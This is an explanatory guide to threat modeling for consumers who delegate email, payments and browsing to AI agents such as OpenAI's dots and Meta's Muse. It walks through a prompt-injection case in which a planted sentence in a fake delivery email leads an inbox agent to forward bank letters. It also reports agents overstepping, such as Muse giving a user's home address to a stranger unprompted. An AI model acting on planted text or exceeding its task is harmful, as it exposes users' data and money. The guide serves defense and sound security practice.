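# Practical threat modeling for ordinary users who delegate tasks to AI agents

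## What a personal agent can reach and how it can cause harm

Threat modeling means working out in advance what a person or an organization could lose, how the loss might happen and how to prevent it. Software engineers have done this for decades, mostly for systems they build themselves. It now concerns people who have never built software, because large companies offer them AI agents. In these systems a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes actions for a person, such as sending email, clicking on websites or making payments. A chatbot can help word an email, but an agent can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it with nobody else involved, as Ortutay (2026) explained in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*.

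*Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers* (Onofri, 2025), a presentation from the web standards body W3C, uses the example of copying Barcelona's public holidays from a government website into a workplace calendar. A person can do this by hand, or a programmer can write a script that downloads the dates, logs in and enters them. An agent can do it from a one-sentence instruction: it opens a browser, finds the dates and requests permission to use the person's login. The programmer sets every step of the script in advance, while the language model generates the agent's steps as it goes, based partly on what it finds on the page. This flexibility accounts for much of the usefulness of agents and a good part of the danger.

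### Ways into a person's accounts

The crudest way to give an agent access to an account is to share the password. A user who enters an email password in an agent's settings lets the agent do everything the account allows, usually including changing the password, and can revoke that access only by choosing a new one.

An access grant is narrower. It lets an agent use an account with only certain powers, such as reading, and the user can revoke it without changing the password. Most people have seen the screen where Google or Apple asks them to approve one, such as letting an app see their calendar. How narrow a grant is depends on what the service offers and what the person ticks. A single checkbox may be the only difference between letting an agent read email and letting it also send email, though the risks are very different.

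Many websites offer no grants. On those sites, an agent can work through a browser where the person is already signed in, and the website has little means of telling the agent's clicks from the person's. Agentic browsers, which let an agent read pages and act on them, are built for this. Signed-in sessions are seldom read-only, so an agent on a shop's website can do more or less what the customer can. Companies have started to keep passwords away from the model. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) describes one such arrangement, which lets OpenAI's software use sites that need a login without revealing the credentials to the model. This prevents the model from leaking the password, but it doesn't limit what the agent does once it is signed in.

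Stored payment cards raise the same issue. Some services now give the agent a card number that works only once, which protects the real number from a dishonest shop, but the agent can still buy the wrong thing.

An agent with access to a laptop can also reach any files in the folders open to it, such as tax returns, scanned passports and old letters. People tend to know less about what is in their downloads folder than about what is in their email.

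### Dots and Muse

Two products show what a person without technical training can get today. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026. Each dot has its own computer and browser in OpenAI's data centers and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). A user can also give it access to a laptop. It keeps working between conversations. It starts with what ChatGPT has already stored in its memory about the user, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

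At first only subscribers to the more expensive plans could have a dot. On December 2 OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus at no extra cost. Ortiz (2026), who had long been skeptical of agents, covered the change in *Dots opens up* and described a happy experience trying the product. After Ortiz tapped a tab in the phone app and completed a short setup, the dot began sending observations without further input. This account suggests that little in the process prompts a new user to ask what the dot can see.

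Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched its AI agent Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent can also fill out forms, negotiate for the user and make unprompted suggestions, such as a grocery list based on a recipe video saved on Instagram.

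| | Dots (OpenAI) | Muse (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Adults on ChatGPT Plus, Pro and business plans, in supported regions | Adults in the US; free for most uses |
| Where it runs | Its own cloud computer and browser; the user can add a laptop | Its own cloud computer and browser |
| Accounts | More than 4,000 apps, through plugins | Apps the user chooses; for email, reading only or sending too |
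| Website logins | ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password | Logins the user types in, held in secure storage; 1Password support announced |
| Payment | Purchases with the user's approval; ChatGPT's Wallet feature in the US | One-time card numbers from the payment service Link |
| How the user reaches it | ChatGPT, Slack, Teams; text messages for some US users | The Muse app or WhatsApp |

Both companies have the agent ask before it buys anything, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts. In practice, agents can do less than the announcements describe. TechSpot reports that Amazon blocked Muse's attempts to shop there, saying the agent did not properly identify itself, and that Amazon is also working to keep out agents from Google and OpenAI.

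### A threat model in five questions

Onofri uses four questions that the security author Adam Shostack proposed in 2014. They ask what the team is building, what might go wrong with it, how the team will respond, and whether the work was good enough. They suit a team that can redesign its product. Someone who can change only a few settings, or decline to connect an account, does better to start from what is at stake. For that person a threat model is a structured answer to five questions:

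1. What is there to lose?
2. Who or what could cause the loss?
3. By what route?
4. How bad would it be, and is there a way back?
5. What would prevention cost, in money, time and convenience?

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. To do this, the agent must be able to find the receipt, which is probably in the user's email, and write to the store.

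If the agent botches the refund, the user misses out on $300 that was never certain to come. Access to the mailbox puts much more at risk. The mailbox holds years of emails, some about health or money, and most websites send their password-reset links there, so a person who can read it can often take over other accounts. A stranger who manages to steer the agent, a thief who gets into the user's ChatGPT account, or a simple mistake could cause harm through the agent's connection to the mailbox and its ability to send messages. A store can cancel an order and a bank may return a payment, but a private email can't be taken back once the recipient has read it.

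To prevent the harm, the user could leave the mailbox unconnected and hand over the one receipt, which takes a minute. But then the dot will not notice the next price cut by itself, which was its appeal. Whether the trade is worth it depends on the mailbox and on how often televisions get cheaper. A threat model does not settle that question, but it helps the user compare the $300 with access to the mailbox, and the setup screen is unlikely to offer that comparison.

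The five questions don't cover how likely the loss is. Engineers often try to estimate that, but a person at home has almost nothing to base an estimate on. They can, however, look through their mailbox to see what it contains.

### Where the harm comes from

The second question is who or what could cause a loss. For a personal agent, there are five main answers, and only some involve a criminal.

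Overreach is an action by an agent that goes beyond the task it was given, whether or not an attacker is involved. TechSpot reports that Muse gave a user's home address to a person on Facebook Marketplace and invited that person over, without the user's permission. Sellers do give buyers their address sooner or later, so the step may well have looked like progress on the task. Overreach also includes plain errors, such as booking the right hotel for the wrong weekend or paying a bill that the user paid yesterday. Better models will make fewer errors of that sort, but it is less clear that they will overreach less. Persistence is a large part of what people want from an agent, but it can lead to overreach. The day before it announced dots, OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that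 the company had to balance this against unauthorized actions.

Add-ons involve companies other than the agent's provider. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT's add-ons, called plugins, as packages of instructions, connected apps or both. Suppose a user installs a plugin that turns recipes into shopping lists, and its developer later sells it to someone who wants to find out what else is in the user's files. OpenAI reviews a plugin before it is first published. After that, according to OpenAI's guidance for developers, changes on the developer's own server can reach users once they pass automated checks, while new written instructions need a fresh submission. Such updates are routine, so a plugin that a user checked carefully in October may be somewhat different by December.

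An agent's account is also worth stealing. If a woman uses the same password for ChatGPT and an old shopping site, and the shopping site leaks it, a thief can sign in to her ChatGPT account unless a second sign-in step stops him. A few years ago he would have found some conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list what such an account can now contain, including connections to banks, a credit report, health records, email and calendars. The account can also serve as the login for other companies' products. The thief can also give orders to the dot, which obeys whoever has signed in. Requests for approval offer little protection because he can approve them himself. Since September the account has had a security history with the time, location and device of recent sign-ins, which helps users who check it.

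The last source of harm that needs no trickery is the provider, which stores what the agent handles and may use it even when nothing malfunctions. TechSpot reports that Meta ran an internal experiment in which human contractors handled Muse's calls, and rolled it back after employees raised privacy concerns. In that setup, a contractor could learn why a user is phoning a clinic, though the user may assume that only software will know. Meta says it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems. It also says people can opt out of having their interactions train its models, so they are included by default. It plans to release a version later this year that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it." This suggests that Meta can access data in the present version. Other companies may also handle the data, as when users text their dot and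 OpenAI passes the messages through a company named Linq.

### How a planted sentence becomes an action

The fifth source of harm, prompt injection, is unique to language models. It is text in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. In *AI Injection Attacks*, Eric Lawrence, who works on security at Microsoft, calls such an agent a "confused deputy" because it still has the user's authority but is working for whoever wrote the text. He says this is the danger people ask about most.

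Suppose a man has his agent go through his inbox every morning, answer routine emails and list the rest. He has given it permission to read and send email. An attacker who knows only his address sends him an email that looks like a delivery notice. In it, the attacker includes a sentence meant for the agent, perhaps in white text on a white background, asking it to forward emails from the man's bank to an outside address and presenting this as a normal part of sorting the mail.

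In the morning the agent's software fetches the new messages and gives their text to the model together with the man's standing request. The model then chooses the next step, which is usually to summarize the delivery notice and move on. Sometimes, though, the model treats the planted sentence as part of the task and chooses to search the mailbox for letters from the bank, then to send an email with those letters attached. The software carries out both steps because the man allowed searching and sending. His email company has no obvious reason to object, since an app he approved is doing things he approved. He still gets his list, and it may look the same as on any other morning.

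The attacker succeeded without breaking in or using a password because a stranger could put text in front of the model, and the agent could both read private letters and send information out. If the man had granted only read access, the agent could not have emailed the letters. An agent with a browser might still have been able to paste them into a form on a website.

An attacker does not always have to wait for the user to ask for something, because some plugins can now start a task when something changes in a connected app. OpenAI gives the example of ChatGPT preparing a summary when new information arrives in a channel. Restricting the agent to reputable websites also offers little protection because, as Lawrence points out, those sites are full of text by other people, such as comments, advertisements, and snippets from elsewhere.

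Developers try to show the model which words come from the user and which are only material to work on. They put markers around each part and train the model to give the user's words priority. This helps, but the markers are themselves part of the text. A language model takes in the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the email as one long sequence of word fragments, with no separate channel for instructions, and computes what should come next from the whole sequence. Training only makes the model tend to follow some sentences and disregard others, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings. Onofri adds that a model may behave differently even when the input is the same, so passing one test with a planted sentence does not guarantee passing the next.

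Computers have had this kind of problem before. They keep programs and data in the same memory, and attackers learned to send data that overflowed its allotted space and ran as a program. About twenty years ago, processors gained a feature that marks parts of memory as data the machine must not run. Web pages, which mix text with small programs, had similar problems and needed similar fixes. Lawrence wonders whether a language model could have such a clean division between instructions and data, but admits to not understanding the models well enough to say. Lawrence says only that the common design plainly lacks one.

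Even a clean division would leave a problem, because the man wants his agent to act on his mail. If the dentist's office emails to ask him to confirm Thursday's appointment by replying, the agent should reply. But that is also a request from someone else, in the same form as the planted sentence. To tell them apart, the model has to judge who probably wrote each one, what the man would want, and what would happen if it guessed wrong. People also get this wrong, which is why fraudulent emails worked long before agents existed.

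## The case for separating accounts, data and devices

An agent that reads strangers' email will sometimes misjudge what its user wants, but the user can limit the harm in advance. Suppose the man whose agent sorts his inbox had kept his bank's letters in a mailbox the agent could not open. The agent could not have found them, however cleverly the planted sentence was worded. People who favor this separation worry more about what an agent can reach than about how well it behaves.

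A limit of this kind holds because something outside the model enforces it. When an agent with a read-only grant tries to send an email, the email company's server checks the grant and returns an error. The server does not interpret the planted sentence, so an attacker can't get past it with better wording. The same check blocks an agent that has misunderstood its task, a plugin whose new owner wants to misuse it, and a thief who has signed in to the user's ChatGPT account. The user doesn't need to predict which of these will happen or how likely each is.

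### Least privilege

Engineers call the idea least privilege. Its classic statement is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sets out eight principles for protecting computers shared by many people. They wrote that every program and every user should have only the privileges needed to complete the job. The main benefit they gave was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. In one of their examples, an airline might let a human reservation agent make and cancel bookings for passengers he can name but not print the whole passenger list, even if it has no reason to suspect him of anything.

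"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) offered design principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. It described preventing all unauthorized use as a negative goal, since proving success would require showing that every possible threat had been anticipated. This was hard even for engineers who could read the programs they were protecting. A person at home cannot do it for an agent whose behavior varies from day to day, but can check whether the agent is connected to a mailbox.

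Another of the eight principles is to start from no access and add permissions one at a time. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that mistakes then tend to be harmless, because a program that lacks a permission it needs will fail and somebody will notice. Excess permission can go unnoticed in normal use. For example, a personal agent that can't see the calendar will report the problem the first time someone asks about Thursday's schedule, but it may have needless access to a health app for years before anyone notices.

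Several security specialists warn consumers about the access they give AI agents. Hed Kovetz told CBS News in October 2026, for *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, that he would love the help but trusts no commercial agent with his email, banking details or health records, because someone could take advantage of the agents or they could "go beyond the scope of what they are told to do." Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, says in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) that the same access that makes agents productive can endanger their users. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026) quotes Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, as saying that the danger of agents that shop "comes down to permissions."

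Kovetz practices complete separation, so he gets none of the help that agents would have given him. Most of what follows explains how to get some of that help back.

### The lethal trifecta

Least privilege is awkward to apply to a job like "deal with my email," because the privileges necessary for it seem to be all of them. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives users something more definite to look for. Willison, a programmer who coined the term prompt injection, lists three things that are dangerous in combination:

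- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have supplied
- a way to send data out

If an agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send data out, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent send them that data. Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of theft. The ability to send data is easy to overlook because it doesn't require an email account. Willison notes that an agent can leak data by loading an image from a website or giving the user a link to click, because the web address can contain the stolen information.

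A layperson can apply this to any task by asking whether, during the job, the agent could see something they would hate a stranger to have, read something a stranger wrote, and send a message out. For the television refund from the previous section, all three answers are yes if the agent works from the whole mailbox. If the user gives it only the receipt, the first answer is close to no, because a stranger can do little with the price of a television.

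Willison thinks sending is usually the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful. Since June 2026, ChatGPT has had a setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says it is meant for people at elevated risk, not everyone, because it removes some functions.

Software that detects planted instructions isn't enough on its own. Willison is scornful of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If a filter has a 95% chance of catching each message, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 20 messages has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. Sending 20 emails costs almost nothing. Repeated attempts don't help the attacker against a mailbox that the agent can't open.

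The best objection to separation is that models are getting much harder to fool. In August 2026 Willison discussed a test that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had commissioned for its programming agent. An outside company made 720 attempts to plant instructions, and none succeeded against three recent models. This is a strong result, but at the usual 95% confidence the true success rate could still be as high as one in 240, and even that figure assumes that real attackers would try the same sorts of thing as the testers. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation, and he resolved to work harder on running agents without data or tools that could cause harm. Resistance to planted instructions also doesn't protect against a thief who has the user's password, because the thief's instructions look genuine.

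### The Rule of Two

Willison's three conditions describe the theft of data. An agent can also do harm without revealing anything, for instance by paying a false invoice or canceling a hotel. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers this as well. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, according to the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session:

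- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

Before delegating a job, a user can ask which of three things the agent could do without: text from strangers, the user's private data, or the power to act. If the job needs all three, the agent should not work on its own. A person or some other reliable safeguard should supervise it and check its work before it acts.

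Meta considers a spam message containing instructions for an email agent to forward the inbox. The designer can restrict the agent in one of three ways: let it read only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends; run it without any sensitive data, as in a test system; or let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Only the restriction on sending is practical at home. Much of the mail people want help with comes from strangers, including couriers, clinics and landlords, and an agent can't sort mail it has no access to.

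For travel, Meta suggests letting the agent search the web and have access to the traveler's details, but having a person confirm each reservation or deposit. An agent that only does research, such as comparing hotels, can visit any website if it uses an isolated browser with no logins.

An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a task. In Meta's example, it starts on the open web without private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens anything sensitive. A person can imitate this by researching a trip in one conversation and handling the private part in another, ideally typing in the flight number by hand, since pasted text may contain a planted instruction. Separating conversations works less well with agents that keep memories between them.

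Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and is not sufficient against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule is also meant for developers, and companies still sell agents with all three properties. Ten months after publishing it, Meta launched Muse, which can read and send a user's email and browse the web. Under Meta's rule, an agent set up that way should not work unsupervised. Muse asks before it buys anything, and a second AI monitors it, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. It is debatable whether these safeguards count as a reliable check.

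### Six ways to separate, from least effort to most

A compartment is a set of accounts, data and devices that a person keeps apart so that a failure inside it does not reach the rest. Even a crude division helps. Brookings' *Should consumers and businesses use AI assistants* warns that connecting several sources of personal information can multiply the risks substantially. Suppose strangers can reach an agent through three channels (email, web pages and shared calendars) and the agent can open four stores of private data (mail, files, health records and bank statements). That makes 12 combinations of channel and store. If the person splits these into two compartments, one with two channels and one store and the other with one channel and three stores, only five combinations remain (2 × 1 + 1 × 3). The count does not measure how serious each combination is.

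A read-only grant is the easiest separation to set up. It lets the agent look at an account but not act in it, and the user can choose it in a minute by unticking a box on the approval screen or, with many agents, later in the settings. The agent can then prepare a reply, but the user has to send it, which becomes tiresome at twenty replies a day.

Even read access to an account can harm people other than the user who grants it. Rosanna Bellini, an assistant professor at New York University, warns in NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts* that linking a joint or custodial account can expose a spouse's or child's finances without their consent. Some tasks don't require linking an account. Someone who wants help with a budget can type in rough monthly totals for housing, transport and groceries, as experts suggest in IBTimes UK's *Using AI for Financial Advice?*, instead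 of sharing bank statements.

**A separate browser profile.** Chrome, Edge and Firefox let one person keep several profiles, each with its own logins, saved passwords and history. A new profile separates the agent from every website where the user is already signed in, much as Meta's browser without logins does. Creating one from the browser's menu takes a few minutes, and the user should leave syncing off because it would copy the saved passwords across. The agent then works only in the new profile, where the user signs in to the few sites it needs. The agent will keep running into login pages, and the user has to remember which window is which. An agent with its own cloud browser starts without the user's logins, so its user only has to limit which sites they sign in to there.

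The bank login is the one to withhold from an agent. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, citing the news site Axios, reported in October 2026 that major US banks were finding agents operating inside customers' accounts. In many cases the customers had given out their username and password, against the banks' terms of service. Within days Bank of America was telling its customers to stop, according to Collins (2026), *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*. A full bank login gives the agent the same access as the customer, so nothing in the account is kept separate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions its owner has authorized.

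**A separate email address** keeps routine mail apart from the mail that controls a person's other accounts. It is free and takes about ten minutes to set up. The user then gives the new address to shops, airlines and newsletters, or sets up rules in the old mailbox that forward mail from those senders. Password resets, family letters and anything from a bank or doctor stay in the old mailbox. Moving everything over takes weeks of small changes, and afterward the user has two inboxes to check. Whoever controls the new mailbox can also reset the password of any account that uses it, so the shops registered there should not have the user's main card on file.

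A card with a limit separates the agent's spending from the rest of the user's money. Some banks and card companies issue virtual cards, which are extra card numbers with no physical card, and let the customer set a maximum for each. A prepaid card also works, as does a second checking account with a small balance and no overdraft. In November 2025, Willison similarly advised programmers to let agents see only credentials for accounts with strict spending limits.

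A one-time card number, like those Muse uses, doesn't cap spending unless it also has a limit. Purchases through the payment service Link can come with some protection, though, including free returns and cover for some lost or damaged goods, according to Tom's Guide. The brokerage Robinhood goes further with special accounts for agents that isolate the money, set limits and include an off switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, although the customer carries the risk. Any cap can cause a payment to be declined at a bad moment, particularly at hotels and car rental desks, which often put a hold on more than the bill.

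**A separate user account on the computer** matters only if the agent runs on the user's own machine. On Windows and macOS, a standard (non-administrator) account normally can't open documents in other accounts. This keeps the agent away from the tax returns and passport scans in the main account. Setting one up takes perhaps twenty minutes in the system settings, but the user then has to switch accounts to work with the agent and move files through a shared folder.

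**A separate device.** Running the agent on an old laptop that has been erased and set up afresh separates it from the data and programs on the main computer. Setup takes an evening and may cost some money, and the owner then has another machine to keep updated. Most of the benefit disappears if the owner signs in to all their usual accounts on it. Users of dots and Muse already have something similar, because those agents run on computers in the companies' data centers. But Muse's computer holds the user's data as well as the agent, as Ortutay reported. This arrangement protects the user's laptop but doesn't separate the agent from the mail and documents the user has given it.

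So the measures that take the most work are not always the most useful. Someone who uses a cloud agent would gain much more from a second email address than from a second laptop, which would help very little. Each measure can also fail for technical reasons, which a later section covers.

The main argument against separation is that it makes the agent less useful. In *AI Injection Attacks*, Eric Lawrence agrees that an isolated agent could do little damage even under an attacker's control, but he points out that it also couldn't do what people want, such as booking a table for two, ordering flowers and emailing a reminder to the user's wife. That is true of a completely isolated agent, but one with limited access could still do most of these tasks. The restaurant needs a name and a phone number, the flowers need a payment card with perhaps $80 on it, and the reminder needs permission to email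 one person. The drawback is that someone has to arrange this access in advance, which takes away much of the appeal of delegating the job in one sentence.

Saltzer and Schroeder saw this difficulty too. Their last principle was that protection must be easy enough for people to apply routinely and automatically, and they warned that users will make errors if they have to translate what they want into a very different language. "Keep my sister's letters private" is hard to translate into grants, profiles and forwarding rules. A later section covers whether the effort is worthwhile.

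### A household with $8,000

Ruth has $8,000 in her main bank account and wants an agent to sort her email, book travel and pay her bills. Her monthly bills are $1,400 for rent and about $175 for electricity ($70), internet ($60) and phone ($45). She plans to visit her brother in spring, and the flight costs $640.

The quick way is to connect her mailbox with permission to read and send, give the agent her debit card, and let it sign in to her bank to pay the rent. This would take ten minutes and probably work well for months. But everything she has would then be in one compartment, so one malicious email could lead to her bank account through a password reset. The worst case is an empty account and the loss of her private correspondence. Fast Company Middle East quotes a warning from Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, that such systems could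 leak medical information or "even deplete bank accounts."

Instead Ruth goes through what she owns and asks what each job really needs.

| Asset | Access the job needs | Worst outcome if misused | Can she undo it? | Compartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main mailbox, with password resets and family letters | None | A stranger reads her letters and takes over other accounts | Accounts perhaps, privacy no | Ruth's own |
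| New mailbox for shops, bills and travel | Read, and draft replies | A stranger learns her address, orders and trips | No, but she can live with it | Agent's |
| $8,000 in the main account | None | Someone transfers all of it | Uncertain | Ruth's own |
| Card with a $200 monthly limit | Card number | $200 goes on the wrong things | Often, by refund or dispute | Agent's |
| Rent of $1,400 | None | A missed or double payment | Usually, perhaps with a fee | Ruth's own, as a scheduled bank payment |
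| Flight for $640 | Web search, without logins | A poor recommendation | Yes, if she reads it before paying | Agent's for the search, Ruth's for the payment |
| Passport scan and tax returns on her laptop | None | Identity theft | Only with long effort | Ruth's own |

Email is the hardest to separate. Ruth wanted help with all of it, but the agent handles only the part she cares about less. Forwarding rules send shop and travel mail to the new address, where the agent sorts it and drafts replies for her to send. The emails she has been putting off answering stay in the main mailbox, and she still has to answer them herself.

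Travel is easier. The agent compares flights in a browser where nobody is signed in, and Ruth spends five minutes buying the ticket and entering her passport number on the airline's own site. She sets up the rent once as a scheduled payment at her bank, which needs no AI. The agent reads the three smaller bills as they arrive in the new mailbox, points out any that look too high, and pays them from the capped card.

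The card changes her maximum loss, the most a person could lose if everything inside one compartment were misused. For purchases, this depends on how the agent pays. The figures below apply if her main account has no overdraft and her bank sets no daily limit.

| How the agent pays | Maximum loss on purchases |
|---|---|
| Debit card on the main account | $8,000 |
| Card with a $200 monthly limit, which Ruth checks before each new month | $200 |
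| The same card, if she does not look for three months | $600 |
| A $200 card that tops itself up from the main account whenever it runs low | $8,000 |

With the cap, the worst-case loss from purchases is $200 instead of $8,000. This calculation doesn't require estimating how clever attackers are or how reliable the agent is, but it does depend on details that are easy to get wrong. A card that refills automatically provides no cap, and a monthly limit allows repeated losses unless the user checks the charges regularly. Someone who misuses the card on January 31 and again on February 1 can take $400 in two days.

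The cap does not make a bad purchase less likely. AARP recounts an early case in which an agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Ruth's three bills leave $25 of room under the cap, so if that happened before they came in, her card would pay for the eggs and then decline one of the bills. Even without a bad purchase, a cold month that pushes electricity to $110 would take the total to $215, and one payment would fail. She could raise the limit to $250 and accept a maximum loss of $250. The cap also limits only what leaves her account. If the agent signs her up for a year of something at $50 a month, the card will eventually decline a payment, but the seller may still expect the rest.

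Ruth's agent still has all three parts of the lethal trifecta inside its compartment. It reads mail from strangers, knows where she lives and what she buys, and can send data out through its browser, so an instruction planted in what it reads might work. But she has limited the harm to mild embarrassment and the loss of at most a month's allowance, and she might reasonably decide that this is enough protection.

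### Upkeep

Arrangements like Ruth's tend to weaken over time. One evening the agent asks for a login to finish a task, and she is tired and gives it. Nothing bad happens, so the agent keeps the login. A good time to review the agent's access is when the card statement arrives, since she has to look at that anyway.

Users can review an agent's access in the agent's own settings and on the security page of the email account or other service it connects to. ChannelNews' *Meta's New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* notes that Muse's users can choose which apps it may reach and revoke that access later. A service's security page usually lists every app with access, including ones the user has forgotten. Users can revoke any access that has gone unused since the last review. Access granted for a single job, such as a login for one trip, should end when the job is over. It also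 helps to check scheduled tasks, because an agent may still be carrying out a request from months ago.

Revoking a grant stops future access but does not delete what the agent has already copied, so the user may have to delete stored files and memories separately. Revoking can also interrupt a job halfway. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same dilemma with shared files, where letting someone finish may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive, but cutting them off at once may cause severe disruption. In a routine review, the user can wait for a pending booking to go through before revoking access, but in an emergency it is better to revoke immediately, even if the booking is lost.

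If something does go wrong, the order of the first steps matters:

1. Stop the agent, then revoke its grants from the email account's own security page. That works even if a thief controls the agent's account.
2. Freeze the card the agent uses, which most banking apps allow in a few seconds.
3. On a device the agent can't reach, change the password of the main mailbox and sign out everywhere else. The mailbox comes first because it can reset the others. The agent's account comes next, then any account whose password the agent knew.
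4. Look for changes that would outlast a new password, such as a forwarding rule, an unfamiliar recovery address or a newly connected app.
5. Call the bank on the number printed on the card, and report any payment that looks wrong. Delay can affect who bears the loss.
6. Save the agent's activity history, with screenshots if necessary, and warn anyone who may have received a message from it.

Alliant Credit Union's *Financial information to avoid sharing with AI* tells people who have shared too much with an AI to start by deleting the chat. That makes sense when someone has pasted in a tax return. But if money is missing, the chat may be the best record of what the user asked for and what the agent did, so the user should keep it until the bank has seen a copy.

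## The case for approving actions and setting personal rules

Ruth keeps her passport scan in a folder her agent can't open. She books a walking tour through a small travel agency, which asks for a copy of the photo page. She can send it herself, or she can open the folder to the agent, which could then send anything in it to anybody. She would rather let the agent send only this scan, and only to this agency. Some people think protection should come from users' decisions about particular actions like this one, because the user knows things nobody else does, such as the fact that she booked a tour.

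No company can make such decisions for all its customers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes a hypothetical product that blocks passport details from going to any website except those of recognized airlines. This rule would be too strict for a customer who uses a specialty booking service and too loose for one who never wants an agent to share a passport. The same person may also need different decisions at different times. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting email, which may be right or wrong depending on what the email contains, whether the account is for work, and whether the user is clearing out junk or erasing something sensitive.

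The tasks people most want to delegate also tend to require their most sensitive documents. A visa application requires a passport and bank statements, and an insurance claim requires medical bills. An agent without access to such documents is little help. Human assistants pose the same difficulty. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, looked into having one and noticed "how few of our existing structures support intermediate permissions."

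### Privacy as appropriate flow

This view is based on contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum developed to explain what is wrong with public surveillance. Other people in a store can see what a shopper buys, so theories that equate privacy with secrecy had trouble explaining why anyone should object when a company records those purchases. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that people who gather or pass on information must follow the norms of the setting it belongs to.

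On this account a patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, while a priest who repeats a confession violates it. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists five things that a norm about information has to specify:

- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition on which it passes, such as in confidence, with consent or because a law requires it

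For Ruth's scan, the subject is Ruth, the sender is her agent, the recipient is the travel agency, the information is a passport page, and the agency receives it in confidence. Changing any of these five can turn an ordinary email into a breach. Nissenbaum has become more sympathetic to adding a sixth item, how the recipient uses the information. Ruth would probably agree, since she doesn't mind the agency using the scan to book her tour but would mind finding it in a marketing database.

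The access grants in the previous section look crude compared with this list. Permission to send email settles who the sender is but leaves the other four open. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which tries to build Nissenbaum's theory into agents, describes three typical ways a message gives away too much. The agent may include more detail than the task needs. It may put information where too many people can see it, such as in the description of a shared calendar event. Or it may leave out the sensitive fact but include enough for the recipient to deduce it, as when an agent asks a hotel for a fridge to keep insulin in. A compartment doesn't prevent any of these if the agent needed the information for its job.

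Nissenbaum's theory gives the user limited authority. Consent from the person the information is about is only one transmission principle among many, and Nissenbaum criticizes the "notice and choice" approach of most websites, which treats any practice as acceptable if people had a chance to refuse it. If Ruth's brother joins the tour and she taps "Allow" on an email with his passport attached, her approval does not make sharing the passport appropriate. The theory does support judging each flow of information in its setting, which the user is often best placed to do.

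It's also hard to know the setting in advance. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may turn one instruction into actions across several services, each with its own norms. This is a serious problem for rules written months ahead, but less so when the user is asked just before the agent acts, because the document and the recipient are both known by then.

### From a preference to an enforced rule

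A permission system works in three steps. The user states a preference, the system derives an internal rule from it, and something has to enforce that rule when the agent tries to act.

*AC4A* (2026) describes a research system that shows all three steps. A user types that the agent may look at the calendar for July. A language model turns the sentence into a formal permission, which the user can check and edit before it applies. If the agent tries something the permission doesn't cover, the system blocks it and shows the user what additional permission it needs. Mistakes are still possible. For example, when two permissions overlap, deleting one may leave the agent with access through the other, so the user has to keep track of overlaps.

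Michael and Roesner sort permission systems by how they handle each step.

| Step | Options, roughly from least user control to most |
|---|---|
| Stating a preference | No choice; plain language; labels such as public or private; a menu; structured rules; program code |
| Deriving the rule | No user input; a model predicts it from the request or context; a model translates what the user wrote; ordinary code translates it; the system uses it exactly as written |
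| Enforcing the rule | Nothing but the agent's own compliance; outside apps; a second model; code that a model writes; fixed code; the user, case by case |

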